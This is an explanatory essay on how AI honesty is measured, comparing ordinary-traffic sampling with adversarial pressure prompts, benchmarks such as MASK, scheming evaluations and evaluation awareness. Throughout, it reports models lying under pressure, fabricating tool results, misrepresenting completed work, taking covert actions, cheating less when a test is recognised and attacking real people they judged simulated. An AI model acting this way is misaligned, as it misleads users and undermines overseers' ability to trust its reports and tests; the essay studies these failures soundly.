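# Ordinary user requests and adversarial prompts as evidence about model honesty

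## Deciding what counts as dishonesty and over which requests

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to what people type. People use them to look up facts, draft documents and write software. Increasingly, the models also work as agents that search the web, edit files or run code for the user, then report what they did. In either role, the user often has no practical way to check the reply, so it matters whether the model states what its own information supports. Researchers call this honesty and distinguish it from accuracy, which is whether the statements are true.

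Evaluators gather evidence about honesty in two main ways. They can write prompts (messages to the model) that push it towards saying something false and count how often it does, or they can examine its answers to ordinary user requests. The two methods often give very different figures for the same model, and they can rank two models in opposite orders. Anyone using such a figure has to know what behaviour it counts and which requests it covers.

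### Mistakes, fabrications, overstated certainty and lies

Suppose an assistant falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case to show that the statement alone reveals little about why the model made it, since different causes can produce the same words. The model may have lacked good information and produced a plausible completion. It may have had mixed evidence available and agreed with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an aim, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve.

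To call a claim an honest mistake, an evaluator needs outside facts showing that it is false and some sign that the model had no better answer to give. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looks for that sign by asking the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms and, if the answers agree, treating the answer as the model's belief. A model with a false belief is inaccurate, but it lies only when it contradicts its belief in order to get someone to accept the statement. A good score on a factual quiz is poor evidence of honesty, because across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to rank higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60).

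On this definition, a lie does not have to be false. Someone who thinks a bridge is unsafe but tells a driver it is safe has lied, even if the bridge turns out to be safe. Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, but *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, faults the dictionary version for requiring falsity. *Truthful AI* (2021) also separates honesty from truth. It calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if what it states is true, and undeluded if what it believes is true.

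A knowing lie is the hardest label to support, because the evaluator must show what the model believed when it answered. One source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before their answer and that companies often hide from outsiders. Another is consistency. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, give the example of a model that always names Intel when asked who made the first commercial microprocessor, but always names AMD when the person mentions being a loyal AMD customer. A model that named AMD in both cases would have a wrong belief, and one whose answers varied without a pattern would be guessing. Their main test looks for a wrong answer to a hard question alongside a right answer to an easier, related one, but they acknowledge that a model that can't handle hard questions produces the same pattern. They therefore also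 require the errors to lean consistently in one direction, which helps, though a flawed way of solving the problem could also cause a consistent lean.

Many failures in everyday use fall between a mistake and a lie. A quiet fabrication is an invented fact, source, action or result that the model presents as real in an otherwise normal answer, so the user has no cue to doubt it. A familiar example is a reference to a paper that does not exist; Shi and colleagues report rates from 6% to over 90% in the studies they reviewed. An evaluator can use outside sources to check whether a paper exists, but needs the agent's records to check claims about the model's own work, such as a test it never ran. Neither kind of evidence shows that the model knew its claim was false, but a claim can be a quiet fabrication even if the model did not know.

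Overstated certainty is a different case because the claim itself may be true, but the model expresses too much confidence in it. Showing this requires either doubts in the model's chain of thought or evidence that it had little information to support the claim.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI turned distinctions like these into categories and counted them in real conversations. The table draws on their work, and its rates are for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT traffic from March 2026. The last column gives the evidence that would normally settle a disputed case.

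| Category | What the model does | Cases per 100,000 replies | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents information as true although its chain of thought indicates that it is not | 322.3 | Chain of thought |
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have finished the task or answered the question without doing so | 259.1 | The work itself, set against the request |
| Conceals uncertainty | Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 246.8 | Chain of thought, or the material available to the model |
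| Lying about tools | Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 206.8 | Log of tool calls |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search | 35.2 | Log of tool calls |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 34.5 | The reply alone |
| Claims background work | Tells the user it is working in the background when it is not | 8.3 | Record of running processes |

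The first row covers only inventions that the model identifies as untrue in its own reasoning, so it excludes a fake reference that the model never questioned. The figure of 322 is therefore closer to a rate of knowing falsehood than to a rate of false statements, which could be far higher. It also depends on the graders, the models or people who label each reply, and on their access to the chain of thought. Without that access, the categories are harder to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, acknowledges that honest mistakes can be hard to tell from strategic misconduct when a monitor sees only actions.

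Some researchers define deception without referring to belief or intent. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, borrow a definition from the study of animal behaviour. They call an output deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and if misleading the recipient would help the model carry out its instructions. Shi and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. This avoids a long argument about whether machines have intentions, but it means that Shi and colleagues count a reference invented by habit as deception, while Ren and colleagues would not call it a lie. The broad definition suits an evaluator who wants to know how often users are misled, but a claim that a model lies requires the narrow one. A total that combines the two counts measures neither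 how often users are misled nor how often the model lies.

Even the broad definition is hard to apply to replies that contain no false sentence but mislead through omission or framing. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that all of them tested fabrication, nine tested omission and only three touched on misleading framing. Published dishonesty rates mostly concern false statements, so a model that misleads by choosing which facts to include can score well on them.

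### Two ways of drawing prompts, and the cases between

An ordinary request is one that a user makes in normal use of a model, without trying to make it fail. An adversarial prompt is one that an evaluator writes or selects because it is likely to make the model fail. Honesty researchers rely heavily on pressure prompts, which are adversarial prompts that give the model a reason to say something it has elsewhere shown it believes is false. Ren and colleagues, for example, set tasks such as writing press statements and grant proposals in which telling the truth would make the goal harder to achieve.

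Ordinary requests and adversarial prompts differ in how the evaluator picks them, and the wording may not show which is which. A real user's message is an ordinary request when it arrives in a random sample of traffic, but it becomes an adversarial prompt once someone puts it in a test set because an earlier model handled it badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for both kinds of sample. On difficult conversations picked from real use, GPT-5.5 broke the company's harassment policy in 17.8% of cases. On a broad sample of recent conversations, OpenAI estimated the rate at 0.056% of replies, about 320 times lower. Harassment is not dishonesty, but the gap shows how much selection alone can change a measured failure rate, even when every conversation in both samples began with a real user.

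Several common tests fall between ordinary requests and adversarial prompts. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as containing one. These requests are genuine, but they are more likely than most to produce errors. Another test gives GPT-6 Astra a task that would normally call for a web search while the search tool is out of service, and the evaluators check whether the model admits this. The request is ordinary, and a user might encounter a broken search tool, but much less often than in the test, where the tool is always broken.

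In Taylor and Bergen's experiments, models play simple games for points, choosing a move and then sending the other player a message about it. Nobody tells the model to lie, but in some games a false message can earn it more points. Wu and colleagues also remove the incentive and give models logic puzzles about who can contact whom among made-up people. These puzzles are harmless, but people rarely send them to chatbots, so the results do not show how often models are dishonest in ordinary use.

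### The prevalence formula

Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of responses in a stated population that show a given behaviour. To see what each kind of test contributes to it, divide everything users ask into kinds that do not overlap. Let *p* be the share of requests that belong to a kind, and *f* the share of replies to that kind in which the model shows the behaviour. Then, for *n* kinds,

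prevalence = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*f*ₙ

Reliability engineers call the list of shares an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines it as the probability that a demand on the system falls in each category, and adds that demands within a category should be similarly difficult. Otherwise *f* depends on which examples the tester happened to pick.

The shares matter more when a model performs unevenly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the reliability of two models on a pair of reading tests, then changed only the assumed mix of tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 90.9% on one test and 55.2% on the other, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). A nine-to-one mix in favour of the easier test gives a simple weighted average of 87%, and the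 reverse mix gives 59%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly, and its estimate moved little. The mixes were illustrative and, as is usual, nobody had measured them in real use.

An adversarial test estimates *f* for only a few kinds of request. It can't estimate *p*, because the evaluator decided how many prompts of each kind to include. Ren and colleagues found that Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of their examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. To convert either figure into a rate of lying in use, we would need to know how often users put a model in such positions and how often it lies in other situations.

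Even the estimate of *f* depends on which prompts the tester selected. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that produce the failure, estimates a quantity that is undefined until someone specifies a distribution over attacks. Two teams that both report lying "under pressure" may therefore be estimating different quantities.

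A random sample of ordinary requests contains each kind of request in roughly the proportion that users send it. The fraction of dishonest replies therefore estimates the overall rate of dishonesty, and the evaluator doesn't have to list the kinds. But rare kinds barely appear. If one request in 10,000 puts the model under pressure to lie, a sample of 10,000 will contain about one.

### An invented example with two models

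In this made-up example, one request in 10,000 puts a model under pressure to lie. Model A lies on 40% of those requests and on 0.05% of the rest. Model B lies on 10% of those requests and on 0.5% of the rest.

| Per 100,000 requests | Number of requests | Lies by model A | Lies by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under pressure | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| All others | 99,990 | about 50 | about 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 54 | about 501 |

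A would do four times worse than B on an adversarial test made of pressure prompts. In actual use, B is dishonest about nine times as often as A. Both results are correct, and no improvement to the adversarial test would reconcile them, because nearly all of B's lies come from requests the test does not include.

The ranking in use depends on the mix of requests. With these failure rates, A becomes the more dishonest model once more than about one in 68 requests is pressured. A general chatbot, at one in 10,000, is far below that threshold, but an agent used mainly to negotiate with suppliers might be quite close to it.

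### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can lie, no matter how common or rare the situation that produced it is. Adversarial prompts are the efficient way to find such a case because the evaluator can go straight to the situations where a lie is most likely.

Estimating how often dishonesty occurs, or its prevalence, requires either a representative sample or trustworthy values for both factors in the formula. It also requires a named population. The GPT-5.4 rates in the table above come from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations. They exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A firm about to give an agent access to its code therefore cannot use that table to estimate its own risk.

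Which of two models ranks as more dishonest can change from one adversarial test to the next, although people often treat an adversarial score as settling the question. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3% of runs of one test when it had a weak goal and in 21% when it had a strong one. OpenAI's earlier model o3 was almost always honest on that test, but it deceived more than GPT-5 on others in the set and had the higher average deception rate. Comparing models therefore requires choosing a mix of requests first, and that mix should match what the buyer or regulator expects to face.

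It should also specify how much each failure matters, since the formula gives every lie the same weight. An evaluator who cares about harm can multiply each term by the harm that kind of lie does. In the invented example, model A becomes the worse choice only if a lie told under pressure does more than about 150 times as much damage as one told in an ordinary reply. That ratio is plausible if the lie under pressure is a false safety certificate and the ordinary one is a padded book summary.

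## What adversarial tests can establish about honesty

The adversarial tests in common use differ in how evaluators choose the prompts and how they turn the replies into a score.

### Pressure prompts and the MASK score

Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, concerns one checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each example has a human-written pressure prompt of one of six kinds. In one kind, the system prompt (standing instructions from a business or developer) privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. Other kinds ask the model to invent statistics, finish a draft that already contains falsehoods, or just produce disinformation.

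The model first answers the pressure prompt, then three neutral questions that establish its belief. If the answer is yes or no, it also gets two indirect questions. A second language model records which position, if any, each reply takes, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them.

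The published score is

honesty = 1 − P(lie)

where P(lie) is the share of all examples in which the model contradicts its own belief. Evasive replies do not count as lies, and neither do replies from a model that has no consistent belief, so both raise the score. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the MASK prompts but left those cases out:

honesty = clear statements that match the belief ÷ all cases with a clear statement and a clear belief

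On this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's beliefs were accurate in 86.5% of cases, but it was honest in 69.0%, so its answers often contradicted accurate beliefs. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it was honest slightly more often, in 74.2% of cases.

The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. The table below shows the percentages each formula gives when applied to the counts that Ren and colleagues published.

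| Model | Honest | Lies | Evasive or no belief | 1 − P(lie) | Honest share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64.2 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51.5 |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model whose beliefs were accurate only 23% of the time, has the best published MASK score of any model in the study because it so rarely combined a clear belief with a clear statement. When it did, it lied about as often as it told the truth. MASK scores from different documents are comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

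MASK's labels on individual replies are also open to dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compared them with the verdicts of a grader that read the whole conversation, and found low agreement. The grader frequently found lies in replies that MASK had passed as honest, and when the researchers checked by hand, they often sided with the grader. One reason may be that MASK tests each reply against a single proposition, so a reply could mislead people about something else and still pass. In an example set in a church, the proposition is that the staff are aware of rodents in the building. The researchers consider this less of a problem for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular reply is a lie. That seems right, provided the errors affect every model about equally.

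### Staged scenarios

MASK mostly judges single replies. In staged scenarios, evaluators give the model a task and follow its conduct over many steps. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes such tests, developed with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. The tests count covert actions, which OpenAI defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7%.

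This definition includes withholding information, which MASK is not designed to measure. It also requires the act to be deliberate, and the evaluators relied on the chain of thought to judge that. OpenAI acknowledges that the results hold only if people can read and trust that reasoning.

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a long work project. A model completes 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup while another model acts as its supervisor, giving feedback and asking for revisions. Events disrupt the work, such as survey data going missing or investors threatening to withdraw their money unless a report arrives in two weeks. Afterwards, a third model reads the full record and marks each exchange as deceptive or not. Over 20 runs per model, it flagged 21.4% of exchanges as deceptive for Claude Sonnet 4, 41.4% for o3 and 79.3% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek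 V3.

The 13% and 41.4% figures for o3 do not conflict. They come from different situations, and Xu and colleagues count vague or evasive answers as deception even when the answers contain no false statement.

A good result on one test may not predict behaviour on another. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players. It found no statistically significant relationship, but 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Winning also takes skill at deception, whereas MASK measures how readily a model lies.

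### Questions that earlier models got wrong

Other adversarial sets use questions that earlier models failed, rather than applying pressure. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) asks about matters on which many people hold false beliefs. For roughly half of the questions, its creators tried drafts on GPT-3 and discarded most of those it answered correctly. Ren and colleagues recount that larger models at first did worse on the test because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. Still larger models later reversed the trend.

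OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, by having writers look for questions that its models at the time sometimes got wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a hallucination rate of 49% on this set for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model. Users do not choose questions because an earlier model got them wrong, so this rate does not mean that half of the facts the model gave users were false. SimpleQA also measures accuracy, although Ren and colleagues note that developers have often presented such results as evidence of honesty.

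OpenAI now builds its main tests of harmful content in a similar way. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI explained that its recent models handled the old standard set almost perfectly, so the set no longer picked up small changes in safety. The replacement, which recent system cards label Challenging Prompts, draws on real conversations and concentrates on cases where OpenAI said "our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". For GPT-5.2, OpenAI also trimmed a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) by removing every example on which all of its models had been consistently safe.

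This is a sensible way to keep a test informative, because a prompt that every model passes cannot show which model is better. But it also removes successes from the count. OpenAI warns that error rates on Challenging Prompts do not represent average traffic. It gives a similar warning about its coding-deception test, which counts false reports about completed work. It chose the tasks in that test to draw out dishonesty.

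### How selection distorts the rate

A model's failure rate on a test set built from its known lies can be far higher than its rate in ordinary use. Suppose an old model lies on 1,000 out of 100,000 ordinary requests, a rate of 1%, and an evaluator gathers those 1,000 requests into a test set. The old model's recorded failure rate on the set is 100%, a hundred times its rate in ordinary use.

Suppose a new model also lies on 1,000 of the 100,000 requests, but the old model lied on only 300 of those. The new model fails on 30% of the test set, so lying appears to have fallen by 70%, even though users would encounter as many lies as before. The other 700 lies are on requests that the old model handled honestly, so the evaluator never included those requests in the test set.

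In symbols, the test estimates

P(new model lies | old model lied) = P(both lie) ÷ P(old model lies)

while the evaluator wants P(new model lies). The bias always favours whichever model did not supply the failures. If the evaluator had built the set from the new model's lies, the old model would have scored 30% and looked like the more honest of the two.

Chance exaggerates the improvement further. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a lie on one run and the truth on the next. In MASK, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples in a single run, but on 42.1% at least once in ten runs. An evaluator who keeps every prompt that produced a lie on one run will therefore keep some that rarely produce one, and the same model will score better on a second run without having changed. Rerunning the old model on the finished set before comparing it with the new one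 corrects for this, but it can't reveal failures that only the new model has.

Tests of OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model may exaggerate its improvement, because the company wrote two new test sets around existing models' failures. On conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the pass rate rose from 27.3% for the August model to 92.6% for the updated one. On conversations about emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Failures on the two sets therefore fell by about 90% and 95%, while OpenAI put the overall reduction in unsatisfactory responses at 65–80%. These figures may not cover the same cases, and much of the gain is probably real, since OpenAI had worked on exactly these problems. But the August model scored so low partly because of how OpenAI chose the prompts.

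MASK has some of this bias too. One criterion for keeping a prompt was that an AI had responded to it deceptively. The high lying rates of early 2025 may therefore overstate how often those models would have lied across a broader range of situations that put pressure on them to lie, and later models look better by comparison.

Scores have risen since then. Shanghai AI Lab measured 93.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 in mid-2025, using its own formula. Anthropic still includes MASK in its safety cards. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its April 2026 card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. These models seldom lie in response to MASK prompts. It is less certain how far the improvement extends to other prompts, partly because 1,000 of the examples have been public since March 2025 and a developer could train on them, deliberately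 or not. Ren and colleagues keep the other 500 private to check for this.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports deception results as comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra on the coding-deception test. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often. Such ratios measure the difference between the models on the chosen tasks. If OpenAI picked the coding tasks because Sol or its predecessors had misrepresented their work on them, the fourfold ratio would overstate the general improvement.

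### Possible behaviours, their causes and rare situations

Selection bias doesn't matter when the question is whether a model is capable of a behaviour at all. For example, the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests that tempt a model to take forbidden shortcuts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat, and the few runs that the graders flagged looked at first like grading errors. But in those runs the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, by enough to change what the solutions did. The post calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, but anyone can check such a case by comparing the description with the code.

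An adversarial test that finds no failures proves much less than one that does. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model will behave well elsewhere. The model may also have recognised the test. On one task, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark.

Adversarial tests are also the best available way to study causes, because the evaluator can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Xu and colleagues varied only how much pressure the disruptive events put on the model. In both models they tested this way, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o, deception rose steadily as pressure went from low to high. At the most extreme level, GPT-4o's rate dropped. Its replies to these obvious crises began to include reminders to itself to be honest and reliable, which may explain the drop. An evaluator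 who tried only the most dramatic scenarios would have underestimated how often GPT-4o deceives under everyday workplace pressure.

Researchers can rarely tell from logs of real use whether pressure makes a model lie. Users who put a model under pressure also tend to ask for different things, and a higher rate of lying in their conversations might be due to those requests instead.

Researchers can change the model as well as the prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B while it answered. The model's honesty score on MASK rose from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about known or supplied facts and smaller on prompts that called for statistics, which were less like the examples the researchers used to develop the method.

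Something that changes a model's behavior in a test may have less effect in other settings. OpenAI trained o3 to read and reason about a set of written rules against covert action and deception before acting, and its covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases. On an internal set of realistic chat conversations, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two reductions are not directly comparable because OpenAI used a different scoring method for the conversations. OpenAI does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

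Adversarial tests can also cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI says that models in use today have little opportunity to scheme in ways that could do significant harm. Finding no scheming in a sample of ordinary traffic may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity. A tester can give an agent a thousand chances to hide a serious safety fault and learn roughly how often it does so. When a single failure could do great harm, that rate may be enough to justify a safeguard, even if nobody knows how often the chance arises in use.

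### Honesty or obedience to a role

A model instructed to speak for a company may shade the truth in the company's favour only because it is playing the role it was given. On this view, pressure prompts measure how well a model follows instructions, and a high lying rate shows that the model plays its assigned role well.

Apollo Research found that when GPT-5 deceived in pursuit of a strong goal, it typically reasoned that the goal in its system prompt overrode its default policy of honesty. In the MASK experiments, Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question meant to take it out of its role, and its answers about whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. They treat this as confirmation that the labels identify real lies, but it is also consistent with GPT-4o playing a role and then dropping it. When they added an instruction to be honest, the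 score of one small model, Llama 2 7B, rose by 12.2 percentage points, so competing instructions probably explain some of the lying.

But obedience cannot explain the differences between models. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, DeepSeek V3 was honest in 45.2% of clear cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 93.5%, on the same prompts. Claude also scored higher on a standard test of instruction following, 91.9% against 81.9%. A model can evidently be good at following instructions and still refuse to lie when they push it to.

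Playing a role is also a poor excuse for a false answer when someone outside the role-play relies on it. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction and direct orders to lie, and chose situations where the text could plausibly mislead a real person. Businesses routinely give models roles, and a customer who gets a false answer from a company's assistant is misled whether or not the assistant was playing one.

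The objection is stronger for some MASK prompts than for others. A person who asks for disinformation knows that the text is false, so a model that writes it is helping to deceive third parties without deceiving its user. A model that denies a fact in its private instructions is deceiving the user directly. The overall score combines these cases, and the evaluators do not separately check whether the model intended to mislead in each case. Results for each kind of prompt are more useful than the overall score to someone who mainly wants to know whether a model will lie to its users.

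Tests that don't assign the model a role avoid this difficulty. In the broken-search test, nobody asks the model to hide the fault, so a model that hides it can't be following an instruction to deceive. A pressure score is best read as a measure of how honest a model remains when instructions or incentives favor dishonesty.

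## Checking whether the model can tell it is being tested

A pressure score predicts behaviour in real use only if the model responds to the test as it would to a real request. Models often detect that a situation looks artificial. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether or not its output mentions this.

Evaluation awareness can distort any safety test, but it matters especially for honesty because a lie needs someone to mislead. A model that suspects a grader is checking for lies has a reason to tell the truth, and if it lies more freely when it sees no sign of a grader, the test understates its dishonesty. The test can also overstate dishonesty, because a model that takes the scenario for fiction may see nobody to mislead and write a falsehood it would never send to a real customer.

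Evaluators should be wary of excusing a model because it said the scenario was fictional. During a security test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Although this case concerns hacking, the same advice makes sense for lies.

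A little algebra shows when recognition biases an honesty score. For a fixed mix of requests, let *a*ₜ be the share that the model takes for tests when an evaluator sends them, and *a*ᵤ the share it takes for tests when real users send them. Let *f*ₐ be its rate of dishonesty when it suspects a test, and *f*ₙ its rate when it does not. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings, then

rate in the test − rate in use = (*a*ₜ − *a*ᵤ)(*f*ₐ − *f*ₙ)

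Suppose a model lies on 10% of requests when it suspects nothing and on 2% when it suspects a test. If it always recognises a particular test, it will lie on 2% of the requests in that test. If it also suspects that 5% of real requests are tests, it will lie on 9.6% of real requests, so the test understates how often it lies to users. The test would not have this bias if the model suspected real users as often as evaluators, or if suspicion did not change what it said.

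### How easily a model can spot a test

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell it was being tested. They compared real ChatGPT traffic with conventional tests and with replayed conversations, in which the model writes a new reply to a past user's message. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 graded the transcripts.

One grader, the detector, read each transcript and decided whether it came from real use or from a test. Another searched the chain of thought for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A third looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone might score the answer.

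The table gives the percentage of transcripts in which each grader found what it was checking for. Scheming tests check for covert or deceptive conduct, reward-hacking tests check whether models exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and capability tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding.

| | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Capability tests |
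|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | 99.99 | 100 | 98.89–100 |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 26.80 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12 | 0.076 | 61.87 | 76.03 | 0.84–29.06 |

The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In real traffic, it mostly raised false alarms when people informally tried out the model's abilities or asked for help with school assignments, which is understandable because these conversations resemble tests.

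The detector's near-perfect score shows that the tests are recognisable, but it probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 recognised them while working. The detector saw the whole transcript and had an explicit question to answer, whereas a model working on a task may never consider whether the task is real. The detector also identified mathematics exams as easily as scheming tests. A model can recognise that a prompt is a test without recognising that the evaluator cares about honesty.

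The 26.8% figure should also be read with care, because nearly all of it comes from one set of about 6,000 transcripts, *Sabotage safety eval*. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 43.7% of those transcripts but in only about 1.8% of the other scheming transcripts. In eight of the 15 scheming sets, including *Broken promises* and *Lying Devin*, it never mentioned one. The same large set inflates the figure for reasoning about oversight in scheming tests, which drops from 62% to about 11% without it. Both lower figures are still roughly 100 times those for real traffic, but an evaluator should not assume that a model will mention being tested in a quarter of the transcripts from any given honesty test.

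Models can develop this habit without any training on alignment tests. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that spoken awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of o3's training meant only to improve its capabilities. A lab called Neo Research found that Chinese models also went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

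The highest recent figure comes from AISI's work on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure covers only that test, and a model that considers the possibility hasn't necessarily concluded that it is being tested. Still, a rate that high leaves evaluators very few runs in which the model didn't consider it.

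### Recognition that the model does not mention

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting only the times it mentions one may underestimate how often this happens. In one scenario, for example, o3 could falsify logs to avoid a penalty. During its later training, reasoning about oversight in this scenario fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

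Researchers can check whether a model recognizes a test without saying so by using a probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from the model's internal activity. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from pairs of short texts. In one pair, the assistant is asked whether it is undergoing an evaluation, and the texts are identical except that it answers yes in one and no in the other. The average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of text gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far the model's activity points that way. Researchers therefore don't have to ask the model whether it is being tested, which might itself make the model suspicious.

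Their best probe classified most prompts as test-like in three of the four deception datasets they examined:

| Dataset | Prompts classified as test-like |
|---|---|
| Insider Trading | 100% |
| Sandbagging | 94.2% |
| Roleplaying | 80.6% |
| AI Liar | 37.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI Liar scored lower because its entries are short and describe more realistic situations. This explanation would help people design honesty tests if it is right, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test it.

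The probe makes many mistakes. Given one random test prompt and one random prompt from real use, it scores the test prompt as more test-like about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 58% for a rule based only on prompt length. Mathematics questions from real users can also score as test-like, so some of the high percentages may reflect formatting or subject matter. The Insider Trading and Sandbagging sets also include dialogues scripted by another model. Still, the results suggest that the model represents deception tests differently from ordinary requests, even when nobody asks it about testing.

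Anthropic has applied a stricter criterion to newer models, according to results from its safety document for Mythos 5.2 that are quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that the document gives little or no information about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell which way to adjust the model's scores.

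### Whether recognition changes behaviour

When GPT-5 came out, Apollo Research thought it had evidence that the model deceived less when it recognised a test. GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14.4% of all runs but in only 7.2% of the runs where it acted deceptively. After improving its graders and repeating the analysis, Apollo withdrew that interpretation. Differences between scenarios explained the pattern, and most individual scenarios showed no significant link between awareness and deception.

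Pooling runs from different scenarios can create a link between lying and not mentioning a test, even if recognizing a test has no effect on whether the model lies. For example, one scenario might be obviously a test and give the model little reason to lie, while another looks realistic and gives it a strong reason to lie. Most of the lies will then come from runs in which the model did not mention a test.

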